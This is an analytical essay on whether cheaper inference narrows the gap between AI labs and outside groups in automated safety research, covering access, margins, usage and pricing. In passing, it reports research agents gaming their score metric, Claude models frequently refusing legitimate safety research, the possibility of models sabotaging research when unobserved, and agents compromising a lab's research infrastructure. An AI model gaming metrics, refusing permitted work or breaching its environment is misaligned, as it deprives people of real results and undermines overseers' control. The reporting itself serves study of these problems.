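# Does cheaper inference narrow or widen the gap between AI labs and outside groups in automated safety research?

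## Who does automated safety research, and what the gap consists of

Automated safety research uses AI agents to do work that AI safety researchers would otherwise do by hand, such as proposing and testing training methods, probing models for unwanted behaviour, and writing the tests that measure it. Labs, the companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), run these agents on their own models. Outside groups are those that do this research without employee access to a lab's models, from university departments to government institutes. Most either rent the public version of a lab's model or download a weaker one.

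The access gap is the difference between the models, permissions and usage volume available to lab staff and those available to outside groups. Price is only one of several causes of this gap, and perhaps not the most important, so cheaper inference alone may not close it.

### Tokens, prices and safeguards

The agents are large language models with tools attached, such as a code editor or a remote server. A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model might handle as "com", "put" and "ation". Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Customers' programs call the model through the lab's API, an interface for outside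 software, and the lab charges customers a list price per million tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million, an agent that uses 4 million tokens in an hour costs $20.

Labs keep the parameters of their strongest models on servers they control. Open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, have parameters that anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. Users who do this pay for chips and electricity instead of a lab's list price.

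Labs also put safeguards around their public models. They train the models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that read the traffic and either block a request or send it to a weaker model. Labs seldom share helpful-only models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. This matters because a researcher who wants to test whether a model would help attack a computer network needs a model that will write the test.

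### What the agents do

An automated researcher proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored its ideas. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. They sometimes cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified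 such entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

An auditing agent probes another model for unwanted behaviour and reports what it finds. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model acts as the auditor and simulates the situation around the target model, while another acts as a judge and scores the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built on Petri to test whether three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside a lab. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no sabotage, though two of the Claude models frequently refused to help with the research. This is limited evidence that the models wouldn't sabotage research, because, as the team points out, a model might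 do so only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

For a model-written evaluation, the researcher supplies little more than a description. Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, tests for a single behaviour, such as self-preservation. Its agents work out what to measure, invent scenarios, play them out against the target model and score the transcripts. Anthropic designed and generated test suites for four behaviours in a few days, and ran them on 16 models. To check Bloom, Anthropic compared ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show a particular quirk, and Bloom told the two apart for nine out of ten quirks.

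People still make many of the decisions in automated safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents optimise against metrics and generate tests, while humans judge whether the findings hold outside the experiment and whether a model has improved or merely learned to score well. Even the delegated tasks require judgement, such as deciding which behaviours to look for. So a group with plenty of tokens but few experienced staff may make limited progress.

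### Who the outside groups are

Experienced staff are scarce everywhere. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

The best list of groups outside the labs is in *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), a LessWrong post of 1 July. It includes evaluators who assess the risk from particular models (METR, Apollo Research), forecasters (Epoch AI), groups that develop techniques for labs to adopt (Redwood Research, FAR.AI), theorists, academic labs, builders of research tools (Transluce, Meridian Labs) and grantmakers. Nardo lists government bodies, such as the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as a "maybe". Nardo leaves out the general public and the staff of labs that trail the leader, who have their own models.

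The line between labs and outside groups is not sharp, because an outside group's position depends on which lab it is dealing with and can change during a project. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR's researchers for safety reviews, which makes METR something close to an insider there. Apollo, by contrast, complained that OpenAI had narrowed its access during a four-month safety pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

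The usual argument for having outside groups do this work, even if labs have the better models, is independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a lab judging its own safety has a structural conflict of interest, because the same company is racing to release, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. They have some evidence that outsiders help, since tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Anthropic similarly said it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral.

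Outside groups can also work on what labs neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading companies and universities. Corporate research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, had declined. The paper found large gaps in research on misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, and uses in healthcare and finance. The data end in March 2025 and cover only published work, so they cannot show what labs study privately, and companies are probably reluctant to publish research on how addictive their own products are.

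A commenter on Nardo's post, addressing lab employees, argues that only one company can lead at a time, so most people who do good safety work, including most of those now at labs, will probably be outside the leading company when the work matters most.

Checking a lab's claims requires that lab's own model, but any cheap, competent model may be enough for work on a neglected topic.

### Using a model and studying a model

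The same commenter distinguishes using AI to speed up work from studying AI, which is important because the two call for different kinds of access. A group that uses a model to do research wants to run the strongest one it can get, at high volume and with few refusals. Depth of access matters more to a group studying a model, which may want to retrain it, read its internal activity, or write the opening of its reply and see how it continues (a technique called prefilling).

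Bucknall and Trager worked out what studying requires from published papers and interviews with researchers. They sort access into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the output
- fine-tuning, or further training
- inspecting the model's internals
- modifying those internals
- background information, such as the training data, or related models of different sizes

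In 2023, sampling a model's outputs was enough for many evaluations. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, often required both inspecting and modifying the model's internals. Limited access had led researchers to drop some agendas, including work on behaviours that appear only in the most capable systems. The models of that time, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are long out of date, but researchers still need access to a model's internals to alter them.

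Many automated projects involve both uses at once, with a different model in each role. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 does the research and retrains small open-weight models such as Llama-3.2-3B. An outside group with an API account and rented chips could copy that arrangement. The British sabotage study would be harder to copy because, although its auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was easy to obtain, it also relied on an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and on the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Souly and colleagues had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. Lower token prices would not have given them access to the snapshot or to that reasoning.

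### Five sources of the gap

Nardo lists five mechanisms that could open an access gap, in order of expected severity: non-release, deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation techniques.

Non-release means a lab never sells its best model, or sells it only to selected partners. Nardo writes that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Nardo expects government caution to make release harder. One reader questioned this because labs need better products to keep revenue growing. That seems a fair objection to permanent non-release, though not to delays.

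The second mechanism is delay, since lab staff may work with a model for months before customers get access. This did little harm when successive models were similar, but the same delay puts outside groups further behind as progress speeds up. Nardo forecasts that the resulting difference in uplift (how many times more productive AI makes a researcher) will grow from twofold to as much as sixtyfold.

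Nardo was relaxed about safeguards, having seen no outside researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work. Several then complained in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become a huge issue for their team's work on AI control, which looks for ways to get safe work out of untrusted models. Another, at the research group Forethought, reported that Claude Fable 5, the public model Anthropic launched that June, blocked conceptual research reasonably often. Lab staff may not face this obstacle. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, cites the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases labs have not deployed safeguards internally. Nardo would reply that labs may come to restrict their own staff too, and that identity checks can let trusted outsiders through.

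Nardo ranks cost and rate limits (caps on how much a customer may run in a given period) low, reasoning that philanthropists could probably cover even a bill of billions of dollars if labs sold their best internal models without a markup. Nardo still expects market prices for frontier models to rise, as larger models and longer runs tie up more chips. The ranking is one person's judgement, with no measurements behind it, and it assumes rich backers; a doctoral student with a few thousand dollars would probably put cost first.

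Elicitation techniques are ways of getting more out of a given model, such as fine-tuning it for a particular task. Nardo ranks them last, arguing that labs already tune their models well for internal work and that the skill should carry over to what outsiders do. That is plausible when the goal is to use a model, but fine-tuning is often the experiment itself when the goal is to study one, so people who study models would surely rank it higher.

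Of the five, only cost responds directly to a fall in token prices.

### Ratio or difference, tokens or results

Even when only cost is considered, "narrowing the gap" could mean reducing either the ratio or the difference between how much research a lab and an outside group run. Suppose a lab runs 100 agent-hours of safety research a day and an outside group runs 10, so the ratio is 10 and the difference is 90. If the price of an agent-hour halves for both and their budgets stay the same, the lab runs 200 and the group runs 20. The ratio is still 10, but the difference doubles to 180. If the price halves only for the outside group, the lab still runs 100 and the group runs 20, so the ratio falls to 5 and the difference to 80. The ratio matters to a funder who wants outsiders to keep pace with a lab's output. Someone who needs one particular audit only needs to know whether 20 agent-hours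 a day are enough to do it.

Agent-hours and tokens are also only inputs. Funders and policymakers want findings that hold up, so the question is whether cheaper inference increases the amount of sound safety research that outside groups complete, both in absolute terms and relative to the labs. A large amount of agent work can produce a result that doesn't hold up. The weak-to-strong agents scored 0.97 on small open-weight models after 800 hours of combined work, but when Anthropic tried their best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, it saw no statistically significant improvement. An outside group could have bought the 800 hours but could not have run the test on Claude Sonnet 4, so it might have continued to believe in the method.

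## Comparing what labs and outside groups pay for inference, and how much they use

A lab that runs its own model pays for chips, electricity and server staff. A customer pays the list price, which covers those costs plus the lab's profit. Labs don't publish what it costs them to produce a million tokens, but their profit margins allow a rough estimate. By that estimate, OpenAI's cost in late 2025 was a little under a third of what customers paid. Anthropic's costs may now be an even smaller share of its prices. Labs and outside groups probably differ more in how much inference they use than in what they pay for it, and the gap in use grew very quickly in 2026.

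### Estimating cost from a margin

The compute margin, m, is the share of revenue from paying users that remains after the cost of running the models for them. If the list price of a million tokens is P, running them costs the lab (1 − m) × P on average. Dividing price by cost gives the lab's cost advantage:

P / ((1 − m) × P) = 1 / (1 − m)

Anthropic charges a list price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from an investment research site. If the margin is 70%, those tokens cost the lab $6, so it can run 3.3 million tokens for the $20 that buys a customer one million.

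The Information, a technology news site, got OpenAI's margins from a single anonymous source with knowledge of the company's finances. They were roughly 35% in January 2024, 52% at the end of 2024 and 70% in October 2025, which gives advantages of 1.5, 2.1 and 3.3. The latest figure is more than a year old. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) adds that the margin covers corporate and consumer products together and that OpenAI declined to comment.

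OpenAI's cost per dollar of sales fell from 65 cents to 30 in under two years, which doubled its advantage over its customers. A lab's advantage can grow even while customers' prices are falling, as long as the lab's costs fall faster.

In this formula, the same increase in margin raises the advantage more when the margin is already high. Going from 35% to 50% raises the advantage from 1.5 to 2, while going from 70% to 85% raises it from 3.3 to 6.7. This makes Anthropic's advantage hard to estimate, because estimates of its margin run from 40% to almost 90%.

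### Anthropic's margin

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025, with $2.7 billion in inference costs and $4.5 billion in revenue. The margin has probably risen a lot since. According to the economist DeLong, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks it rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, which would match OpenAI's last known margin.

Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure from the original filing for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. For the third quarter, Sacra reports $9.863 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.956 billion of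 revenue.

This spending covers more than serving customers, so Sacra warns that it doesn't establish a gross margin. But serving customers can't have cost more than all of Anthropic's compute, so the third-quarter margin was at least 42% and the advantage at least 1.7.

How far the true figure is above that floor depends on how much of the compute went to customers. In 2025 the share was about 40%, based on Epoch AI's figures of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training. At the same share in the third quarter of 2026, serving customers would have cost about $3.9 billion, giving a margin of 77% and a 4.3-fold advantage. But revenue has grown enormously, and the share may well have changed. If customers took 60% of the compute, the advantage would be 2.9-fold.

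Other estimates are higher. Palazzolo's article on the filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, has a figure of 85% in its headline, which would mean an advantage of 6.7 if it is a margin on serving paying users. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a LessWrong post, estimates costs from hardware instead of company accounts. It guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion, while most open-weight models have about 50 billion. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, so they largely determine its running cost.) Even at those sizes, the estimated costs imply gross margins of 83% to 89% on API prices. If the models are bigger, the margins are smaller.

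| Lab and period | Margin | What the margin covers | Cost advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | about 35% | All paying users | 1.5 | The Information |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | about 52% | All paying users | 2.1 | The Information |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | about 70% | All paying users | 3.3 | The Information |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | Gross margin | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | over 70% | Inference (SemiAnalysis estimate) | over 3.3 | DeLong |
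| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | at least 42% | Revenue less all compute and infrastructure | at least 1.7 | Calculated from Sacra |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 83–89% | API prices for two models | 5.9–9.1 | *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* |

Three to four times seems a sensible working figure for a lab's average cost advantage, though it could be much higher for API sales alone. Even with this margin, labs may not be able to afford to sell inference at cost. Anthropic had $1.8 billion left after paying for inference in 2025, and it spent more than twice that on training.

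### What an average margin hides

An outside group that calls a model through the API pays API prices, but the reported margins usually blend API sales with subscriptions. Sacra reports that usage-based sales brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%. Suppose the overall margin is 70%, so that Anthropic spends $30 to serve every $100 of sales. If subscriptions have a margin of only 40%, because heavy users run up large costs, they account for $12.60 of that $30. Anthropic then spends the other $17.40 to serve $79 of API sales, so API customers pay about 4.5 times what it costs Anthropic to serve them. If subscriptions instead have a margin of 85%, because most subscribers hardly use what they pay for, the ratio drops to about 2.9. The blend probably matters more for OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer business.

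Average cost can also differ from marginal cost, which is the cost of running one more token. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. According to the amended filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the short-term compute "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute spending.

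Suppose that short-term chips cost twice as much as contracted ones. The half of the money spent on short-term chips then buys a third of the capacity, and an extra hour on one costs 1.5 times the average hour. A lab with a 70% margin would pay 45% of the list price for additional tokens instead of 30%, so the list price would be 2.2 times the lab's cost instead of 3.3 times. The marginal figure applies when a lab's safety team wants to add a large new experiment.

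The formula also breaks down when lab staff use an unreleased model, since there is no list price to compare with.

### What a lab gives up by using its own chips

A chip that is running safety agents can't serve a customer at the same time, and the revenue a lab forgoes this way is its opportunity cost. According to the notes in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview from around May 2026 that if the company stopped employees from using its models, "we could serve billions of dollars more revenue with that internal compute." Anthropic could sell that capacity because it has built software that lets it move chips between developing models, internal use and serving customers.

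Let f be the share of internal tokens that displace a sale. The full cost of an internal token is then the running cost plus the expected lost margin:

(1 − m) × P + f × m × P

At a 70% margin, an internal token that doesn't displace a sale costs the lab 30% of the list price. If half of internal tokens displace a sale, the average cost rises to 65%, and outside groups paying list price pay about 1.5 times as much as the lab. If all of them do, the lab in effect pays the full list price and has no cost advantage.

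Labs seem to have been short of chips for much of 2026, which points to a high value of f. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* notes that a lack of compute can stop labs from meeting all demand. Anthropic's short-term rentals also suggest a shortage, because a lab with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to pay extra for more.

If demand fell short of Anthropic's plans, its advantage over outside groups would be larger than in a boom, unless it cut its list prices to fill idle chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute even though its customers can leave at any time. In a slump, internal research could therefore use the idle chips for little more than the price of electricity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports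 that revenue growth had already slowed by that quarter.

Labs may also give spare capacity to other research instead of to customers. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A lab's safety researchers may therefore be competing for chips with colleagues who are making the models more capable. Rao said that Anthropic won't let its compute for developing models fall below a set minimum, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. It isn't clear whether safety research counts towards that minimum.

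Running cost is better for comparing what each side can do with a given amount of cash. Opportunity cost is better for predicting how much compute a lab will spare for its safety team or give to outsiders as free credits. A lab with idle chips can give away $1,000 of tokens for $300 or less, while a lab that is turning customers away loses the full $1,000.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use

Labs use their own models heavily despite the opportunity cost. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI ranked researchers by their use of coding agents and valued the tokens at API prices, which an outside customer would have paid. At the 70% margin from October 2025, OpenAI's own running costs would be about $180 and $2,100 a day.

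"Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the data cover most of their agent use. OpenAI gives no separate figure for safety staff, who may use more or less than their colleagues. The closest figure is the cost of Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, which works out at about $3,600 a day. That project was short and intensive, so a safety researcher's ordinary daily use probably costs less.

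This level of use is recent. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts OpenAI's median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose about 40-fold in under five months. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for each day a person worked. An outside group would pay about $560 for that much agent time at the rate of Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents, which cost about $22 an hour.

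A few people use far more. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone elsewhere uses even more. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days by running 100 agents. That is six times Altman's figure, so the two presumably refer to different periods or count different things. OpenAI covered the $1.3 million bill as a research investment. With the agents' "fast mode" turned off, the same work would have cost about $300,000.

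It is hard to know how much research these tokens produce. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Some use may also be wasteful. Axios describes a culture of "tokenmaxxing", with internal leaderboards that rank people by token use, which encourages them to use more tokens rather than produce more research.

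Still, Mink, writing for the newsletter The Rundown AI, makes a reasonable case that heavy use and early access reinforce each other. Lab staff have time to work out how to use a new model before customers get it, and then have the budget to apply what they learned at scale. Mink also says this advantage is hard to measure.

### Matching that usage on an outside budget

The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use at least $7,000 of inference a day, and the next four-tenths use at least $600. At 250 working days a year, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million per researcher, and $600 a day is $150,000. A group that wanted to match OpenAI's research organisation as a whole would have to budget for the mean, which the heaviest users pull well above the median. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the mean would be at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year.

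A hypothetical nonprofit with ten researchers has an annual budget of $3 million and spends most of it on salaries. Matching OpenAI's median inference use at list prices would cost $1.5 million, half its budget. Matching the mean would cost at least $2.35 million, and matching the 90th percentile for every researcher would cost $17.5 million. The nonprofit would have to raise more money or employ fewer people.

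The costs look more manageable for a large funder. Buying at least OpenAI's mean usage for each of the roughly 600 people who do technical AI safety work would cost about $141 million a year at list prices. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was 70 times that amount.

Cost per token explains only part of the difference in usage. If an outside group spends $20 a day per researcher at list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses 30 times as many tokens. If the group could buy tokens at OpenAI's running cost, its $20 would go 3.3 times as far, but the OpenAI researcher would still use nine times as many, because OpenAI spends $180 a day per researcher at that cost. Raising the group's budget from $20 to $180 would therefore help more than cutting its price to OpenAI's cost.

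Ordinary companies face the same constraint. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI, spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

### Discounts open to outside groups

Outside groups can often pay much less than the list price, for example by using prompt caching. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so without caching the group pays full price for the same text again and again. With caching, the lab stores the results of processing earlier text and charges less to reuse them.

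Migdal's *OpenAI Codex pricing* breaks down the cost of one substantial change that OpenAI's Codex agent made to a program in August 2026. The tokens cost $283 at list rates. Of this, $117 went on the main agent's rereading of cached text, which was billed at a tenth of the normal input price and would have cost about $1,170 without the cache. Another $110 went on fast mode, which Migdal had turned on by accident. Caching also saves labs computation on their own agents, so it makes research cheaper for both labs and outside groups without necessarily changing the ratio between their costs.

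Batch processing is sold at a discount for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. It suits an evaluation that sends thousands of independent prompts, but is poorly suited to an agent, which must wait for each reply before taking its next step. With a discount d and a margin m, the lab's advantage becomes (1 − d) / (1 − m). If the discount is 50% and the margin 70%, the advantage falls from 3.3 to 1.7. It would fall by less if the lab runs batch work on chips that would otherwise be idle, because the lab's own costs for that work would also be lower.

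Flat-rate subscriptions offer by far the largest discount. Migdal cites a June 2026 SemiAnalysis test, which found that OpenAI's $200-a-month plan delivered up to $14,000 of tokens a month at list price, or 70 times what the plan costs. The multiple for Claude was about 40. Someone who got that much from the OpenAI plan every month would pay $2,400 a year for $168,000 of tokens, more tokens than the median OpenAI researcher uses. They would pay about 1.4% of the list price, which is less than the roughly 30% it costs OpenAI to provide the tokens.

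Most people will get much less out of a subscription. OpenAI had reset users' limits five extra times, which may have inflated the result, and keeping agents busy enough to reach the limits takes effort. Migdal's experience of completing a similar change every working day on a $200-a-month Claude plan is probably a better guide. At OpenAI's list rates and normal speed, the August change would have cost about $173, so a year of such work would cost roughly $43,000. That is under a third of the OpenAI median, but still 18 times the price of the subscription.

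Subscriptions cover work in the lab's own products, such as Codex and Claude Code, which are good for writing an experiment's code or analysing its results. But an experiment that sends thousands of prompts to a model, such as an audit with Petri or Bloom, normally uses the API, and the group pays by the token. A project can therefore be very cheap only if it mostly involves writing and debugging code rather than testing models.

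Large institutions may not get the flat rate. Migdal found that both OpenAI and Anthropic bill usage on their enterprise plans at list rates, and these are the plans with the security and administrative controls that a government institute is likely to need. A doctoral student with a $200 subscription could easily pay less per token than the UK AI Security Institute. The flat rates are also a subsidy that labs can withdraw, so a funder shouldn't rely on them for a three-year budget.

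### Rate limits

API rate limits typically cap tokens or requests per minute, while subscription limits cap use over hours or weeks. Migdal reports that the five-hour limit on Anthropic's $20 plan was often too low for even one basic change to a large program. In August 2026 OpenAI began testing paid resets of its usage limits, at $80 for subscribers to its $200 plan.

Most outside projects can get past these limits by spending more or waiting longer. The limits matter more to a group that wants to use as many tokens as a lab's heaviest users. Using 100 billion tokens in a month would require an allowance of 2.3 million tokens a minute, used in full day and night. Steinberger's 603 billion would require about 14 million a minute.

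Lab staff don't have unlimited capacity either. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

When chips are short, though, customers may be the first to go without. Podcast Digest suggests that Anthropic deliberately limits customers to protect compute for research. This is the digest's interpretation of Rao's remark about a minimum for model development, and Rao may not have meant that. If the digest is right, a chip shortage shrinks the lab's cost advantage on paper, because the lab's opportunity cost rises towards the list price, but it also tightens the limits on outside groups, who then can't buy the tokens they have the money for.

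## Working out which prices have fallen

"Cheaper inference" can refer to three different prices:

- the price of fixed performance, meaning what it costs to match a given older model
- the flagship list price, meaning what a lab charges per million tokens for its best model on sale
- the cost of a finished task, meaning the total for every token an agent uses before the work is done

The price of a given level of performance has fallen fast for years, while list prices for flagship models have gone up and down. In November 2026, finishing a task with the newest Claude model at full effort cost about twice as much as with the model released two months earlier. Whether research has become cheaper for an outside group therefore depends on whether the group needs the best model available or only one that is good enough.

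### Matching an older model

Epoch AI measured how the price of a fixed level of performance changed on six benchmarks, or standard tests. For each score set by a well-known model, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match it over time and fitted a trend line. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the small open-weight model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. For other scores and benchmarks, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

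These figures only cover prices up to February 2025, and the largest ones are uncertain. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Its data suggest that the 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, and that the trend line is fitted to only four models, released within seven months. The 40-fold rate also depends on how the line is fitted, since the actual prices of GPT-4 and Phi 4 imply a fall of about 26-fold a year.

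A price per token can also mislead, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price on offer at the time. With prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted this equation:

ln(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

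Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The team focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions and 11.7-fold on competition maths. At the science rate, an experiment that costs $1,000 today would cost about $190 in a year. On software engineering, the benchmark closest to research agents' work, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year. But that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

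How fast prices fell also depended on how good a model had to be. Among the science results, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A group that already uses a very cheap, weak model shouldn't expect its costs to keep falling at the headline rate.

Labs benefit from much of this fall too. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight prices as a guide to running costs, since competition between the companies hosting these models keeps profits low. On the science questions, the cost of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models. The ratio suggests that lower profits explain a factor of only about 1.15 a year. The rest came from better models, software and chips, which reduce a lab's own costs as well as its customers' prices. On maths the factor is 2.5. Both estimates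 have wide margins of error.

Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, but its data still cover the same period. More recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and calculates the cost per task. Claude models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud spending, lists the firm's results for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. At low effort, the model scored 54 and cost $3.10 a task. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, never scored above 50, and its cheapest setting cost $4.47 a task, according to Artificial Analysis. If both sets of results come from the same version of the index, as the matching cost figures suggest, the price of Fable 5.1's best performance fell by at least 31% in those ten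 weeks.

### Buying the best model on sale

List prices for flagship models have not fallen steadily like this. The table gives Anthropic's prices up to the start of December 2026 and OpenAI's from late September, in dollars per million tokens. Cache reads are text that a model rereads through prompt caching.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
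| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, which it replaced as Anthropic's best public model. The Decoder reports that the cost of a full Intelligence Index run also doubled, from $4,970 to $9,940, for a 5.7% higher score. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept the same base price. But Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75%. The base price first fell in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced a 20% reduction. Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed the reduced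 price in December.

Whether Anthropic's best model got cheaper during 2026 depends on the customer. The best model available to the public cost $5 per million input tokens before June and $8 in December, a rise of 60%. But in April Anthropic had sold a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. For those partners the price fell by 68% in seven months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same starting price as for Fable 5.2, $8 for input and $40 for output, and says the two are the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can buy the Mythos version.

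OpenAI's flagship in August was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. By late September, its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10, and the new Sol model cost $2. Both labs had cut the price of their existing lines and added a more expensive one above them.

Prices fell most for the cheapest models. PYMNTS reports that during the summer OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of its mid-tier model by 20%. Anthropic cancelled a scheduled price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. After OpenAI's cuts, its flagship cost 25 times as much as its cheapest model, up from five times. The ratio reached 100 with the GPT-6 models.

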